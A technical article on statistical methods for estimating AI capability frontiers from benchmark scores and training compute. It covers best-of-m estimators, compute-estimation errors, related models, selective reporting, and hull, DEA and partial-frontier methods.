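Take the five scores 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, with m = 2. There are ten possible pairs.

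| Score | Pairs in which it is the best | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.165 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.280 |

The estimate is the sum of the last column, 0.59. The sample maximum is 0.70 and the mean 0.52.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. Each group of m models is a random sample of m, so its best score has the correct expected value, and averaging over groups doesn't change that. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same estimator to train language models so that the best of several answers is as good as possible.

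In the running example, m can't exceed five, because there are only five models at 10²⁵ FLOP. The best-of-5 estimates give the true slope on average, but in any one sample the fitted slope is typically off by about 0.016. From the lowest compute level to the highest, the standard deviations of the estimates are about 0.005, 0.011, 0.025 and 0.054, so nearly all the uncertainty in the slope comes from the highest level.

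### Tuning curves

These estimators come from work on language processing, where researchers wanted to compare methods fairly when some had been tuned more than others. A tuning curve plots the expected or median best score against the number of settings tried.

*Show Your Work* gave the first method for estimating the expected curve from one ordinary search. In one test, the researchers tried 50 random settings for each of two programs that sort film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better for budgets of up to 10 tries. A neural network did better for larger budgets, and needed about 16 tries to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. Reporting only the best of 50 would have hidden that the better choice depends on the budget. The researchers made no claim about what more than 50 tries would achieve.

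Their estimator replaces F(y) with the share of observed scores at or below y, which gives the i-th score a weight of [iᵐ − (i − 1)ᵐ] / nᵐ. This is equivalent to drawing the m models with replacement, so the same model can appear more than once in a group. A group with repeats has fewer than m distinct models, which makes the estimate too low. For the five scores above, the estimator gives 0.576 instead of 0.59.

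Tang and colleagues proved that this bias is always downward and proposed the unbiased version. They also showed that the bias can change which method looks better. In simulations with 25 runs of each method, the average estimate for 20 or more tries ranked a simple neural network above an LSTM, although the LSTM was actually better.

*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* later compared a neural network with a simpler model, using random subsets of 15 to 30 runs from 100 runs of each. When m equaled the subset size, the unbiased estimator ranked the wrong model first more often than the older, biased one did. The paper recommends the biased estimator because its lower variance more than makes up for its bias.

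That is reasonable advice when both methods have the same number of runs, since the bias then affects both. A capability frontier is different because the bias is largest where there are fewest models. In the running example, the older estimator's expected values for the best of five are 0.393, 0.492, 0.588 and 0.672. It reduces the noise at 10²⁵ FLOP from 0.054 to 0.045, but it brings back some of the dependence on model counts, and the slope falls to 0.093. The unbiased estimator is the better choice when counts are very uneven.

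### Why estimates fail when m is close to n

With 500 models and m = 5, an analyst can form hundreds of billions of groups, and most pairs of groups have no model in common. With 20 models and m = 15, an analyst can form 15,504 groups, but any two share at least ten models, so averaging over them adds little information. The top score gets 1% of the weight in the first case and 75% in the second. When m = n, there is only one group, and the estimate is the sample maximum.

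The data also contain no information about scores above the highest one observed. Suppose an analyst has 20 models and wants to estimate the best score out of 20. A new group of 20 from the same distribution would have an even chance of beating the best score so far, but any estimate based only on the observed scores gives that outcome zero probability. Tang and colleagues show that this error grows with m, because raising a slightly wrong estimate of F(y) to a high power makes it very wrong. This is why their bootstrap intervals missed the true value so often.

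*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) gives an example using two samples of data from the same two networks, each with 25 runs per network. In the first sample, the LSTM overtook the simpler network after 13 tries according to the unbiased estimator, and after 20 according to the older one. In the second, the LSTM never overtook it according to either estimator. Neither set of curves showed any sign that 25 runs were too few.

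### Exact confidence bands

Lourie and colleagues solve this by putting a confidence band around the whole tuning curve. Their method works because, if scores have a continuous distribution, the true share of models below the i-th lowest of n scores follows a known probability distribution that depends only on i and n. For example, the best of five models has an 80% chance of lying between the 0.63-quantile and the 0.98-quantile, whatever the distribution of scores, so it could be anything from a slightly above-average model to a one-in-fifty result.

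The analyst first calculates a range for the true share of models scoring at or below each observed score, making the ranges wide enough that they all hold at once with the chosen probability. These ranges give an upper and a lower curve for F(y). Raising both curves to the power m gives limits for the distribution of the best of m, and the scores where those limits cross one half are the limits for the median best of m.

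The resulting bands are exact even in small samples, so an 80% band contains the entire true median curve 80% of the time. Lourie and colleagues checked this by trying 1,024 random settings for each of two language models, fitting smooth distributions to the results and drawing simulated samples from them. The bands contained the true curve at the stated rate.

They recommend the median curve over the mean. A very rare but very high score could raise the mean by any amount, so limits on the mean require knowing the highest possible score, and even then they are wider than limits on the median. For a capability frontier, the median also has the advantage of converting exactly into a quantile.

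The bands need about 6.25 × m models to give a useful upper limit for the best of m at 80% confidence. With fewer models, the upper limit is the highest possible score. In their later work on the ceiling, Lourie and colleagues found that the bands from 48 runs had no useful upper limit past 8 tries, while bands built by assuming a shape for the tail still had one past 48.

By this rule, the best of five requires about 31 models at each compute level. In the running example, the levels at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP have enough, but the level at 10²⁴ has only 20 and the level at 10²⁵ has only five. The median best of 34, which is the 0.98-quantile, requires about 210 models, and only the lowest level has that many. Any upper limit on the 0.98-quantile at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

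The guarantee also holds only for independent draws from one fixed distribution, such as a random search over training settings. Leaderboard models don't meet this condition, because they share base models and their developers learn from one another. The result of a controlled search also depends on the range of settings the researchers allow. A narrow range around good settings makes any method look easy to tune, so a best-of-5 score from a careful laboratory's search may be much higher than the best of five models from a leaderboard.

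## Assembling the sample: compute figures, related models and selective reporting

Every estimator discussed so far starts from a list of models, each with a compute figure and a score. Compiling that list requires decisions, some of which change the estimated frontier as much as the choice of target does.

### Estimating compute

For open models, the rule of six operations per parameter per token usually works. The token count must include repeats, so training on the same data twice doubles it. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, Epoch AI counts only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With about 15 trillion training tokens, the active count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. The full count would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high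 and over the EU's threshold.

Outsiders often have to estimate a closed model's training compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of that. The low ends of these three ranges give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high ends give about 7 × 10²⁶. Of the two published figures that differ by a factor of 60, 6.4 × 10²⁵ falls below this range and 10²⁷·⁶ falls above it.

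Developers know far more about their own models. Under EU guidelines, their compute estimates should be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But few developers publish these numbers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems. All 35 with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. An analyst who drops models without an estimate will therefore mostly drop recent closed models, many of which are among the strongest, and will probably underestimate the frontier at high compute.

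Sometimes a developer gives an upper limit on training compute instead of an exact figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. This doesn't give us a figure for any particular model.

### Compute that the figure leaves out

Sources also define training compute differently. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts pre-training plus fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues count only the base model's pre-training. Anyone merging sources that differ in this way has to pick one definition.

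Leaving out post-training usually makes little difference to a model's position on the compute axis, at least while pre-training accounts for most of the compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) attributes 17% of the total compute for a full set of models to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This total excludes the compute used to generate training data in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. At those shares, counting reinforcement learning would multiply the smaller model's compute by 1.25 and the larger one's by 1.39. Both shifts are less than a sixth of an order of magnitude on the log scale.

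The effect on scores can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the exact saving depends on the benchmark.

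A frontier plotted against pre-training compute shows the performance people could get from a base model using the post-training methods of a particular period. If a sample mixes models from before and after reasoning training was introduced, the analyst should label the two groups and fit them separately. The pre-training figure will also become less informative if post-training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

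o1-high reasons for longer than GPT-4o does, so some of its gain came from inference compute, the computation a model performs when it answers. Access to tools such as web search can also raise scores without extra training. If one model had ten attempts and a search engine while another had one attempt and no tools, their scores don't belong on the same frontier.

Distillation causes a bigger problem for the compute axis. A small student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher, and training the student can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. If we also count the teacher's training, DistilBERT's compute is 34 times as high, which moves it about 1.5 orders of magnitude to the right.

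Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on who will use the estimate. A team that already has the teacher needs only enough compute to train the student, but a team starting from nothing needs enough for both. The EU's guidelines include the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) dropped distilled models when estimating how capability depends on compute. The same issue arises with leaderboards of open models. For example, Meta used larger Llama models as teachers for Llama-3.2-1B, and the usual formula leaves out their compute.

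For ordinary derivatives, the base model's compute figure is normally good enough. The EU's test for significant modifications can serve as a rule here. A modification is significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Ignoring a modification below that limit understates total compute by at most a quarter. The analyst should add the extra compute for larger modifications.

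### What compute errors do to a frontier

Epoch AI's 90% error ranges are a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. To see how such errors affect the results, suppose they are normally distributed on the log scale, and an analyst assigns each model in the running example to the tenfold step nearest its estimated compute. Models that fall outside the four original levels are excluded. The table gives the share of models assigned to the wrong level and the slope of a straight line through the median best score at each level.

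| 90% error range | Models at the wrong level | Slope per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0% | 0.050 |
| Factor of 3 | 8% | 0.048 |
| Factor of 10 | 41% | 0.037 |
| Factor of 31 | 58% | 0.029 |

Uneven model counts had already halved the true slope of 0.10, and the larger compute errors cut it much further.

When errors in compute figures put models at the wrong level, a weak model placed too high rarely changes the best score there, but a strong model placed too low can easily become the new best and look remarkably efficient. With errors of up to a factor of 10, the median best score at 10²² FLOP rises from 0.539 to 0.558. At 10²⁵ FLOP it falls from 0.690 to 0.668, because some of the five strong models leave that level and weaker ones replace them.

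Using a quantile doesn't prevent this. The same errors raise the 0.98-quantile from 0.464 to 0.483 at 10²² FLOP and lower it from 0.764 to about 0.73 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table also assumes that each model's compute figure has its own error. On a leaderboard, all derivatives of one base model share a compute figure, so a bad estimate shifts the whole group.

One way to correct for errors in the compute figures is to add random error in increasing amounts, refit the frontier each time, track how fast the slope falls and extrapolate back to zero error. This works only if the stated error ranges are about right. Redrawing every compute figure at random from its error range, refitting many times and averaging shows how sensitive the result is, but the average slope will be even flatter because this adds a second layer of error to figures that already contain one.

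### Floors, ceilings and scales

Random guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%. The usual correction for a raw score y and a guessing rate g is

(y − g) / (1 − g)

which turns pure guessing into 0 and a perfect score into 1. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 42% is attainable at 10²⁴ FLOP on GPQA, the larger set of four-option questions from which GPQA Diamond comes. After correction, this is only 23%.

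The correction removes the average benefit of guessing, but scores still vary by luck. On a test of 200 such questions, the best of five pure guessers would score 29% on average, and the best of 500 would score 34%. If no model in the running example could do the task at all, the best scores would still fall as compute rose, because there are fewer models at the higher levels.

At the other end, mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Such mistakes can be very common, as the title of *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* indicates for one set of hard math problems. Strong models' scores cluster just below this ceiling, where small gaps may reflect large differences in ability.

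Analysts often stretch both ends of the score scale with the logit, log(y / (1 − y)). Going from 50% to 55% raises the logit by 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75. But the logit assumes limits of 0% and 100%. If the true ceiling is 96%, going from 90% to 95% should count as an increase of 1.85. A wrong guess about the ceiling therefore most distorts the transformed scores of the top models, which define the frontier.

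Within a single compute level, the model at a given quantile, such as 0.98, is the same in raw scores and in logits, because the logit keeps scores in the same order. The median best of m doesn't depend on the scale either, but the mean does, which is another small reason to prefer the median. The scale matters when fitting a curve across levels, since a straight line in logits is an S-shaped curve in raw scores.

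The choice of scale matters even more when joining scores from an old test to scores from its replacement. Costa took six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro and fitted a line predicting the new score from the old. A slope of 1 would mean that the two tests differ by a constant amount on the scale used. The slope was 0.98 using logits, 1.31 using raw scores and 1.98 using logarithms. Six models were also too few to establish whether the slope was 1, because a sample that small could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models. I would not put both tests on one frontier on this evidence.

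To avoid choosing a single test, Ho and colleagues estimate one capability number for each model from its scores on several benchmarks. This approach is better suited to long-run trends. Its drawback for estimating a frontier on one skill is that a specialised model's number also reflects its other skills.

### How much 185 derivatives are worth

The 185 derivatives of Qwen2.5-14B from early 2025 share a compute figure and much of their quality, so they provide far less information about compute than 185 independent models would, though how much less depends on the question.

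Suppose the choice of base model accounts for half the variance in scores at a compute level. To estimate the average score across all the bases developers might train with that much compute, n derivatives of a single base are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5)

independent models. For 185 derivatives, that is about two. If the question is how high the best score will be, they are worth about 23 independent models, because the derivatives do still differ from one another. And if we only want to know what people can get out of Qwen2.5-14B, the shared base is no drawback.

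A quick way to check a sample is to calculate its effective number of bases, which is one divided by the sum of the bases' squared shares of the sample. Costa uses this formula for sources of data and finds that 71 results from 16 sources are equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. Zhang and colleagues list 17 bases with at least ten derivatives each in early 2025, and 1,115 derivatives in total. The effective number of bases is 9.8 across the whole range of compute, and a single compute level will have fewer.

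There are three common ways to count related models, and each describes a different population.

| Method | What a random draw represents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count every derivative equally | A random published model | Popular bases dominate |
| Give each base equal total weight | A random base, then a random derivative of it | A base with few derivatives adds a lot of noise |
| Keep one model per developer | A random developer's model | Most of the data goes unused |

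Suppose a compute level has two base models. The popular one has 185 derivatives with an average score of 0.50, and the other has 15 with an average of 0.60. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Counting every derivative equally gives a 0.98-quantile of 0.637, while giving the two bases equal weight gives 0.688. If the popular base had the higher average instead, counting every derivative equally would give 0.701, and equal weight for the bases would still give 0.688. The equal-weight estimate doesn't depend on which base is popular, and it shouldn't if the frontier is meant to describe compute.

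Giving each base equal weight reduces precision. The 200 models then provide about as much information as 55 equally weighted ones would, and they still come from only two bases.

Keeping one model per developer makes sense when some developers upload dozens of near-copies. But if the analyst keeps each developer's best model, a developer with 20 independent models gets an average boost of 1.87 standard deviations over a developer with one. Picking a model at random or always taking the latest release is safer. Even then, the 0.98-quantile will just be the maximum unless the level has at least 50 developers.

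Zhang and colleagues count every derivative equally when they fit their boundary. For a frontier meant to guide training budgets, weighting each base model equally seems better to me, because the training compute went into the base model. I would still publish both versions, since a large gap between them means that one or two base models largely determine the result. Error bars should likewise come from resampling base models together with all their derivatives, much as *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) resamples 117 frontiers rather than the 2,025 predictions made from them.

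### The "Benchmaxx" score

The Llama-3.2-1B derivative with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 0.83 on BBH, while the runner-up scored 0.36. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score is only 0.70 even at 10²⁴ FLOP, over ten times the compute of Llama-3.2-1B.

A high quantile is unaffected by such an outlier only if the group contains enough other models. For early 2025, Zhang and colleagues list 25 derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B. If the outlier were one of those 25 and the analyst treated that base as its own compute level, the 0.98-quantile would be the top score, 0.83. The best-of-5 estimate would give the outlier a weight of one fifth, which would make the estimate about 0.09 higher than if the top score had been 0.36. If the analyst pooled the group with 25 ordinary models from bases with similar compute, the outlier would no longer affect the 0.98-quantile.

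Nobody has established why this model scored so high. It may have trained on the test questions, its uploader may have named the wrong base model, or someone may have found a method that really works. The model's name is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove any of these explanations.

An analyst should keep such a point if the model scores about as well on new questions of the same kind, or if another team gets a similar gain from the same base model. Evidence of a specific fault, such as test questions in the training data, is a good reason to drop it. If the fault is only that the base model was misidentified, the analyst can correct the compute figure and keep the point. When no check is possible, the analyst should publish the frontier with and without the point. If the two versions differ much, there isn't enough data at that compute level to support a frontier.

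Dropping a score just because it is high is a mistake. At 10²² FLOP in the running example, where every score is genuine, deleting scores more than three standard deviations above the mean of their level would have a 49% chance of removing at least one model, always from the very top. It is better to choose the checks before looking at the scores and apply them to every model near the frontier. If the question is whether any small model can do something dangerous, analysts should retest a model with an unexplained high score before discarding the score.

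### Unreported runs

Like maxima, high quantiles of published scores depend on how hard developers searched. They also depend on how many weak runs developers discarded.

Suppose each developer trains k independent models and reports only the best. A reported score is at or below y with probability F(y)ᵏ, where F now describes single runs. Setting this equal to τ gives

F(y) = τ^(1/k)

so the τ-quantile of reported scores is the τ^(1/k)-quantile of all runs. The table applies this to the 0.98-quantile in the running example.

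| Runs per reported score, k | Quantile of all runs | Rise in the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.083 |

With ten runs per report, the boundary rises by about two thirds of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

Reporting only the best of several runs sometimes raises the maximum less than it raises a quantile. With 500 reported models at 10²² FLOP, each the best of ten runs, the expected maximum rises by 0.051, compared with 0.066 for the 0.98-quantile. The maximum was already the best of 500, so making it the best of 5,000 adds relatively little. At 10²⁵ FLOP, with only five reported models, the maximum rises by 0.087. Hidden search therefore affects a quantile less than the maximum at sparse levels, but more at crowded ones.

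If k and the spread of scores are the same at every compute level, the boundary shifts upwards but its slope stays correct. But search effort probably varies with compute. If developers try ten runs per report at 10²⁵ FLOP and one at 10²², the line between those two levels has a slope of 0.12 instead of 0.10. If they do the reverse, because runs are cheaper at 10²², the slope is 0.08.

A developer's private runs are usually similar, which weakens the effect a little. If half the variance in scores is shared by all ten runs, the boundary rises by about 0.06 instead of 0.066.

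Pruning works in a similar way. If the weakest fraction p of all runs at a compute level goes unreported, the τ-quantile of the rest is the

p + (1 − p)τ

quantile of all runs. When half go unreported, 0.98 becomes 0.99, and the boundary in the running example rises by 0.022. When 90% do, it becomes 0.998, almost the same as with best-of-ten reporting. In both cases, the top 2% of what we see is roughly the top 0.2% of what developers trained.

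Weak derivatives push the other way. If a share w of the sample consists of models too weak to come anywhere near the boundary, the τ-quantile of the whole sample is the

1 − (1 − τ) / (1 − w)

quantile of the serious models. When half the sample is weak, 0.98 becomes 0.96. This is why adding 500 very weak models at 10²² FLOP lowered the boundary from 0.464 to 0.440. If 90% of the sample were weak, 0.98 would become 0.80 and the boundary would drop to 0.367. A base model that is cheap to fine-tune probably attracts the most casual attempts, so this is likely to lower the boundary mostly at low compute and make the frontier look too steep.

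Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "substantial selection effects could shift the implied boundary". They don't estimate the size of the shift, and they couldn't have done so from leaderboard scores alone, because the same scores could come from a few lucky runs or from the best of many, with the rest discarded.

Analysts can easily correct for hidden runs if they know how many there are. When each reported score is the best of k runs, the 0.98-quantile of all runs corresponds to the 0.98ᵏ-quantile of the reported scores. For k = 10, that is the 0.82-quantile, which takes far fewer reported models to estimate. If developers instead left out the weakest half of their runs, the 0.98-quantile of all runs corresponds to the 0.96-quantile of the reported scores.

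Usually k is unknown, and its plausible range is wide. On Chatbot Arena, Meta had 27 private variants and Reka had one. If k could be anything from 1 to 27, the right quantile of the reported scores could be anything from 0.58 to 0.98. If reported scores are normally distributed with the running example's standard deviation of 0.08, those two quantiles are 0.15 apart, as much as the gain from 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

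## Drawing an envelope: hulls, partial frontiers and stochastic frontier models

Economists have long tried to estimate the most a farm or factory could produce from given inputs, using data only on what real ones did produce. Since M. J. Farrell's work in 1957, they have developed several ways to draw this frontier. An analyst can apply these methods to AI by treating training compute as the input and the benchmark score as the output.

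### The free disposal hull

The simplest estimator takes the best score among all models that used a given amount of compute or less:

H(x) = the largest Yᵢ among models with Xᵢ ≤ x

where Xᵢ is a model's training compute and Yᵢ is its score. Economists call this the free disposal hull, because it assumes that producers can throw away inputs they don't need. That is reasonable for compute. A laboratory with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could always train the best known 10²³ model and leave the rest unspent, so the hull never falls as compute rises.

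Here is the hull for six invented models, with scores in percent. The last column belongs to a second estimator.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Free disposal hull | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²¹ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 10²² | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| C | 10²²·⁵ | 30 | 38 | 43 |
| D | 10²³ | 42 | 42 | 48 |
| E | 10²⁴ | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| F | 10²⁵ | 54 | 58 | 58 |

The free disposal hull starts at A and runs to the right. It steps up to 38 at B, passes over C, and steps up to 42 at D and 58 at E. It stays at 58 after E, because F used ten times as much compute as E and scored less.

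### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) adds the assumption that any mixture of two observed producers is also possible. With one input and one output, the frontier joins the outermost points with straight lines and never bends upwards. *CP-Agent* (2026) uses DEA to compare AI methods for solving competitive programming problems, with cost per problem as the input and the share solved as the output.

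In the example, the line from B to E passes through 48 at 10²³ FLOP, so D is no longer on the frontier. The line reaches D's score of 42 at 10²²·⁴ FLOP, so by this measure D used four times as much compute as it needed.

The mixing assumption is hard to justify for training compute, though it makes sense for a factory that can run one process in the morning and another in the afternoon. Someone could send half the questions to B and half to E and score 48 on average, but they would have to train both models first, which takes slightly more compute than training E alone.

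The result also depends on the scale of the compute axis. The 48 comes from drawing straight lines on a logarithmic scale. On a plot of raw FLOP, the line from B to E is only at about 40 at 10²³, so D is back on the frontier with 42. The free disposal hull is the same on both scales. It can also follow the S-shaped curves common on hard benchmarks, where scores stay near zero before rising sharply, whereas a DEA frontier runs in a straight line above the bottom of the S.

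When there are several inputs, DEA must weight them, and the standard versions use whichever weights give each model its highest score. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which compares language models' benchmark scores with their energy and water use, therefore also scores each model with the weights chosen for its peers. This problem doesn't arise when compute is the only input.

### Too low without noise, too high with it

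Suppose each compute level has a true ceiling and tests measure scores perfectly. No model can then score above the ceiling, so the free disposal hull can't lie above it. The hull will usually be too low, because the best model anyone trained falls short of the best possible one. The DEA frontier also lies at or below the ceiling, provided that the ceiling never bends upwards.

Measurement error changes this. Suppose models' true scores at some level are spread evenly between 30% and a ceiling of 50%, and a 200-question test adds random error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The table gives the median best score.

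| Models | Without error | With error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| 500 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Adding models brings the best score closer to the ceiling when scores have no error, but pushes it further past the ceiling when they do. Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, note that DEA is inconsistent under two-sided noise of this kind, so its estimates don't settle on the right answer even with unlimited data.

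The hull estimates sparse levels poorly with or without error. Without error, sparse levels have the largest shortfall. With error, a model that scores high by luck at a crowded level sets a minimum for the hull at every higher level, and a sparse level may have too few models to exceed it. In the running example, a model from a lower compute level sets the hull at 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28% of samples.

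The hull does little to correct for uneven model counts. Its expected values at the four levels are 0.543, 0.603, 0.655 and 0.704, almost the same as the expected maxima. A line through the hull's values rises by 0.054 for each tenfold increase in compute, but the true rate is 0.10.

### Estimating the edge itself

If the hull is too low by a predictable amount, an analyst can add that amount back. Daouia and colleagues work out how to do this using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

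They need an assumption about how models thin out near the edge. Write φ(x) for the true ceiling at compute x. For scores y just below it, they assume in the simplest case that the share of all models with compute of at most x and a score above y is approximately

ℓ × (φ(x) − y)^ρ

where ℓ is a constant and ρ, the tail index, describes the shape of the edge. With one input, ρ = 2 means that the density of models drops suddenly to zero at the ceiling. The exponent is 2 because the models counted here occupy a small triangle under the rising ceiling. Halving its height also halves its width, so its area falls by a factor of four. If ρ is above 2, models become scarce before the ceiling, and if it is below 2, they crowd against it.

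Under this assumption, the hull's shortfall follows a Weibull distribution. With n models and ρ = 2, the average shortfall is about 0.886 / √(nℓ). Daouia and colleagues simulated 5,000 points spread evenly under a straight frontier. The formula gives an average shortfall of 0.0125 for this case, and the simulated hull was about 0.0127 too low.

Their corrected estimator ignores the very top score. It takes the k-th best and the 2k-th best scores among models with compute of at most x, and calculates

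ceiling = k-th best + (k-th best − 2k-th best) / (2^(1/ρ) − 1)

The formula works because the kth-best score's distance from the ceiling grows in proportion to k^(1/ρ), so we can estimate that distance from the gap between the two scores. If the 50th-best score is 0.50, the 100th-best is 0.46 and ρ = 2, the estimated ceiling is 0.50 + 0.04/0.414, or about 0.60. The theory also gives a 95% confidence interval, here 0.56 to 0.63.

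When the simulations used the correct ρ, the estimator removed nearly all of the hull's bias. Its 95% intervals contained the true frontier about 95% of the time, even where only about 300 points had inputs that low. In data on 4,000 French post offices, with labor as the input and mail delivered as the output, deleting four outliers changed the hull drastically but barely moved the corrected frontier.

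The results were much worse when ρ also had to be estimated from the data. With about 300 points, the average interval was more than 1.5 wide for a true value of 0.25, and with some choices of k it was over 1,000 wide. Even with 5,000 points, intervals were about four times as wide as when ρ was known. Daouia and colleagues consider estimating ρ reasonable only with more than about 1,000 points at or below the input level being evaluated, and say that good estimates may require several thousand.

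Most economic studies avoid the problem by assuming a sudden edge, with ρ = 2. That is a bold assumption for AI models, because their scores may well thin out gradually towards the top. The scores in the running example are normally distributed, so they have no edge. The 10th- and 20th-best of its 500 models at 10²² FLOP typically score about 0.464 and 0.440. From these scores, the formula with ρ = 2 gives a "ceiling" of 0.52, which is lower than the 0.543 that the best of the 500 models scores on average.

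### A price frontier that rests on two models

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, applied DEA to 318 language models, using prices collected in March 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The input was price per million tokens, and the output was a rough quality score from 0 to 100 based on benchmarks. Only two models were on the frontier, both from the developer Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. The mean efficiency was 0.087, which Du takes to mean that a typical model costs 11.5 times as much as it would on the frontier.

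This version of DEA assumes constant returns to scale, so a model that costs twice as much has to be twice as good to be equally efficient. A model's efficiency is its quality per dollar divided by the best quality per dollar in the sample. Quality scores ran from 35 to 95, a factor of less than three, while input prices ran from $0.01 to $150, a factor of 15,000, so the efficiency scores are mostly a ranking by price. Even a model with a perfect quality score would have to cost less than three cents to be efficient.

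When two points define the frontier, every other model's score depends on them. Among the other vendors in Du's table, the most efficient model is one of Google's, at 0.689. If Liquid withdrew its two models and no unlisted vendor did better than Google, the scores of the other 316 models would all rise by 45%, to a mean of about 0.12, with no change in their price or quality.

Du checked the result by changing the quality scores by 20% in either direction, and the efficiency ranking stayed the same. But a ranking can't reveal this weakness, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order. Allowing returns to vary with scale was a more demanding test, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the old one.

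The same caution applies to Du's estimate that the price frontier improved 4.1-fold during 2024 and not at all in 2025. One or two very cheap releases can produce a jump like that.

An envelope is a good choice when the question is what people can buy today, because a customer can use the cheapest option, however unusual it is. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide a model's cost per attempt by its chance of success, so a model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds a fifth of the time costs $0.50 per correct answer. Their frontier is the lowest such cost among the available models and human experts. But this frontier can only fall as companies release more models, so some of its fall over time would happen even if new models were no better on average than old ones.

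### Partial frontiers

Because a few extreme points can determine a hull, economists developed partial frontiers, which *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* describes as lying well inside the cloud of points but near its upper boundary. There are two main kinds:

- The order-m frontier at x is the expected best score of m models drawn at random from those with compute of at most x.
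- The order-α frontier at x is the score that a fraction α of the models with compute of at most x do not exceed.

These partial frontiers sound like the best-of-m score and the conditional quantile, but they differ greatly because they also include every model trained with less compute. In the running example, the pool at 10²⁵ FLOP contains the five models trained with that much compute and 620 trained with less.

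| Training compute (FLOP) | Models in the pool | Order-0.98 frontier | True 0.98-quantile at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 500 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| 10²³ | 600 | 0.505 | 0.564 |
| 10²⁴ | 620 | 0.533 | 0.664 |
| 10²⁵ | 625 | 0.550 | 0.764 |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the order-0.98 frontier is 0.55, which is below the average score of models at that level (0.60), and about 73% of them would exceed it. The frontier also rises by less at each step (0.041, then 0.028, then 0.017). An analyst could easily mistake this for diminishing returns to compute, although the true gain is 0.10 at every step.

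The order-m frontier has the same problem. The expected best of five models drawn from the whole pool is 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the five models at 10²⁵ FLOP, because on average four of the five drawn come from the lowest compute level.

An order-α frontier with α = 0.98 gives the score a model needs to beat 98% of the models that used no more compute than it did. That score may be useful to a buyer comparing products, but it isn't the best score achievable with that compute.

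Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles*, tested the difference in simulations. They generated outputs that rose with the input, added noise and inefficiency, and compared the order-α frontier with a quantile regression constrained never to fall as the input rises. With one input and a quantile level of 0.9, the results were:

| Points | Average error, order-α | Average error, quantile regression | Mean squared error, order-α | Mean squared error, quantile regression |
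|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.969 | −0.284 | 1.470 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 | −1.018 | −0.031 | 1.404 | 0.042 |

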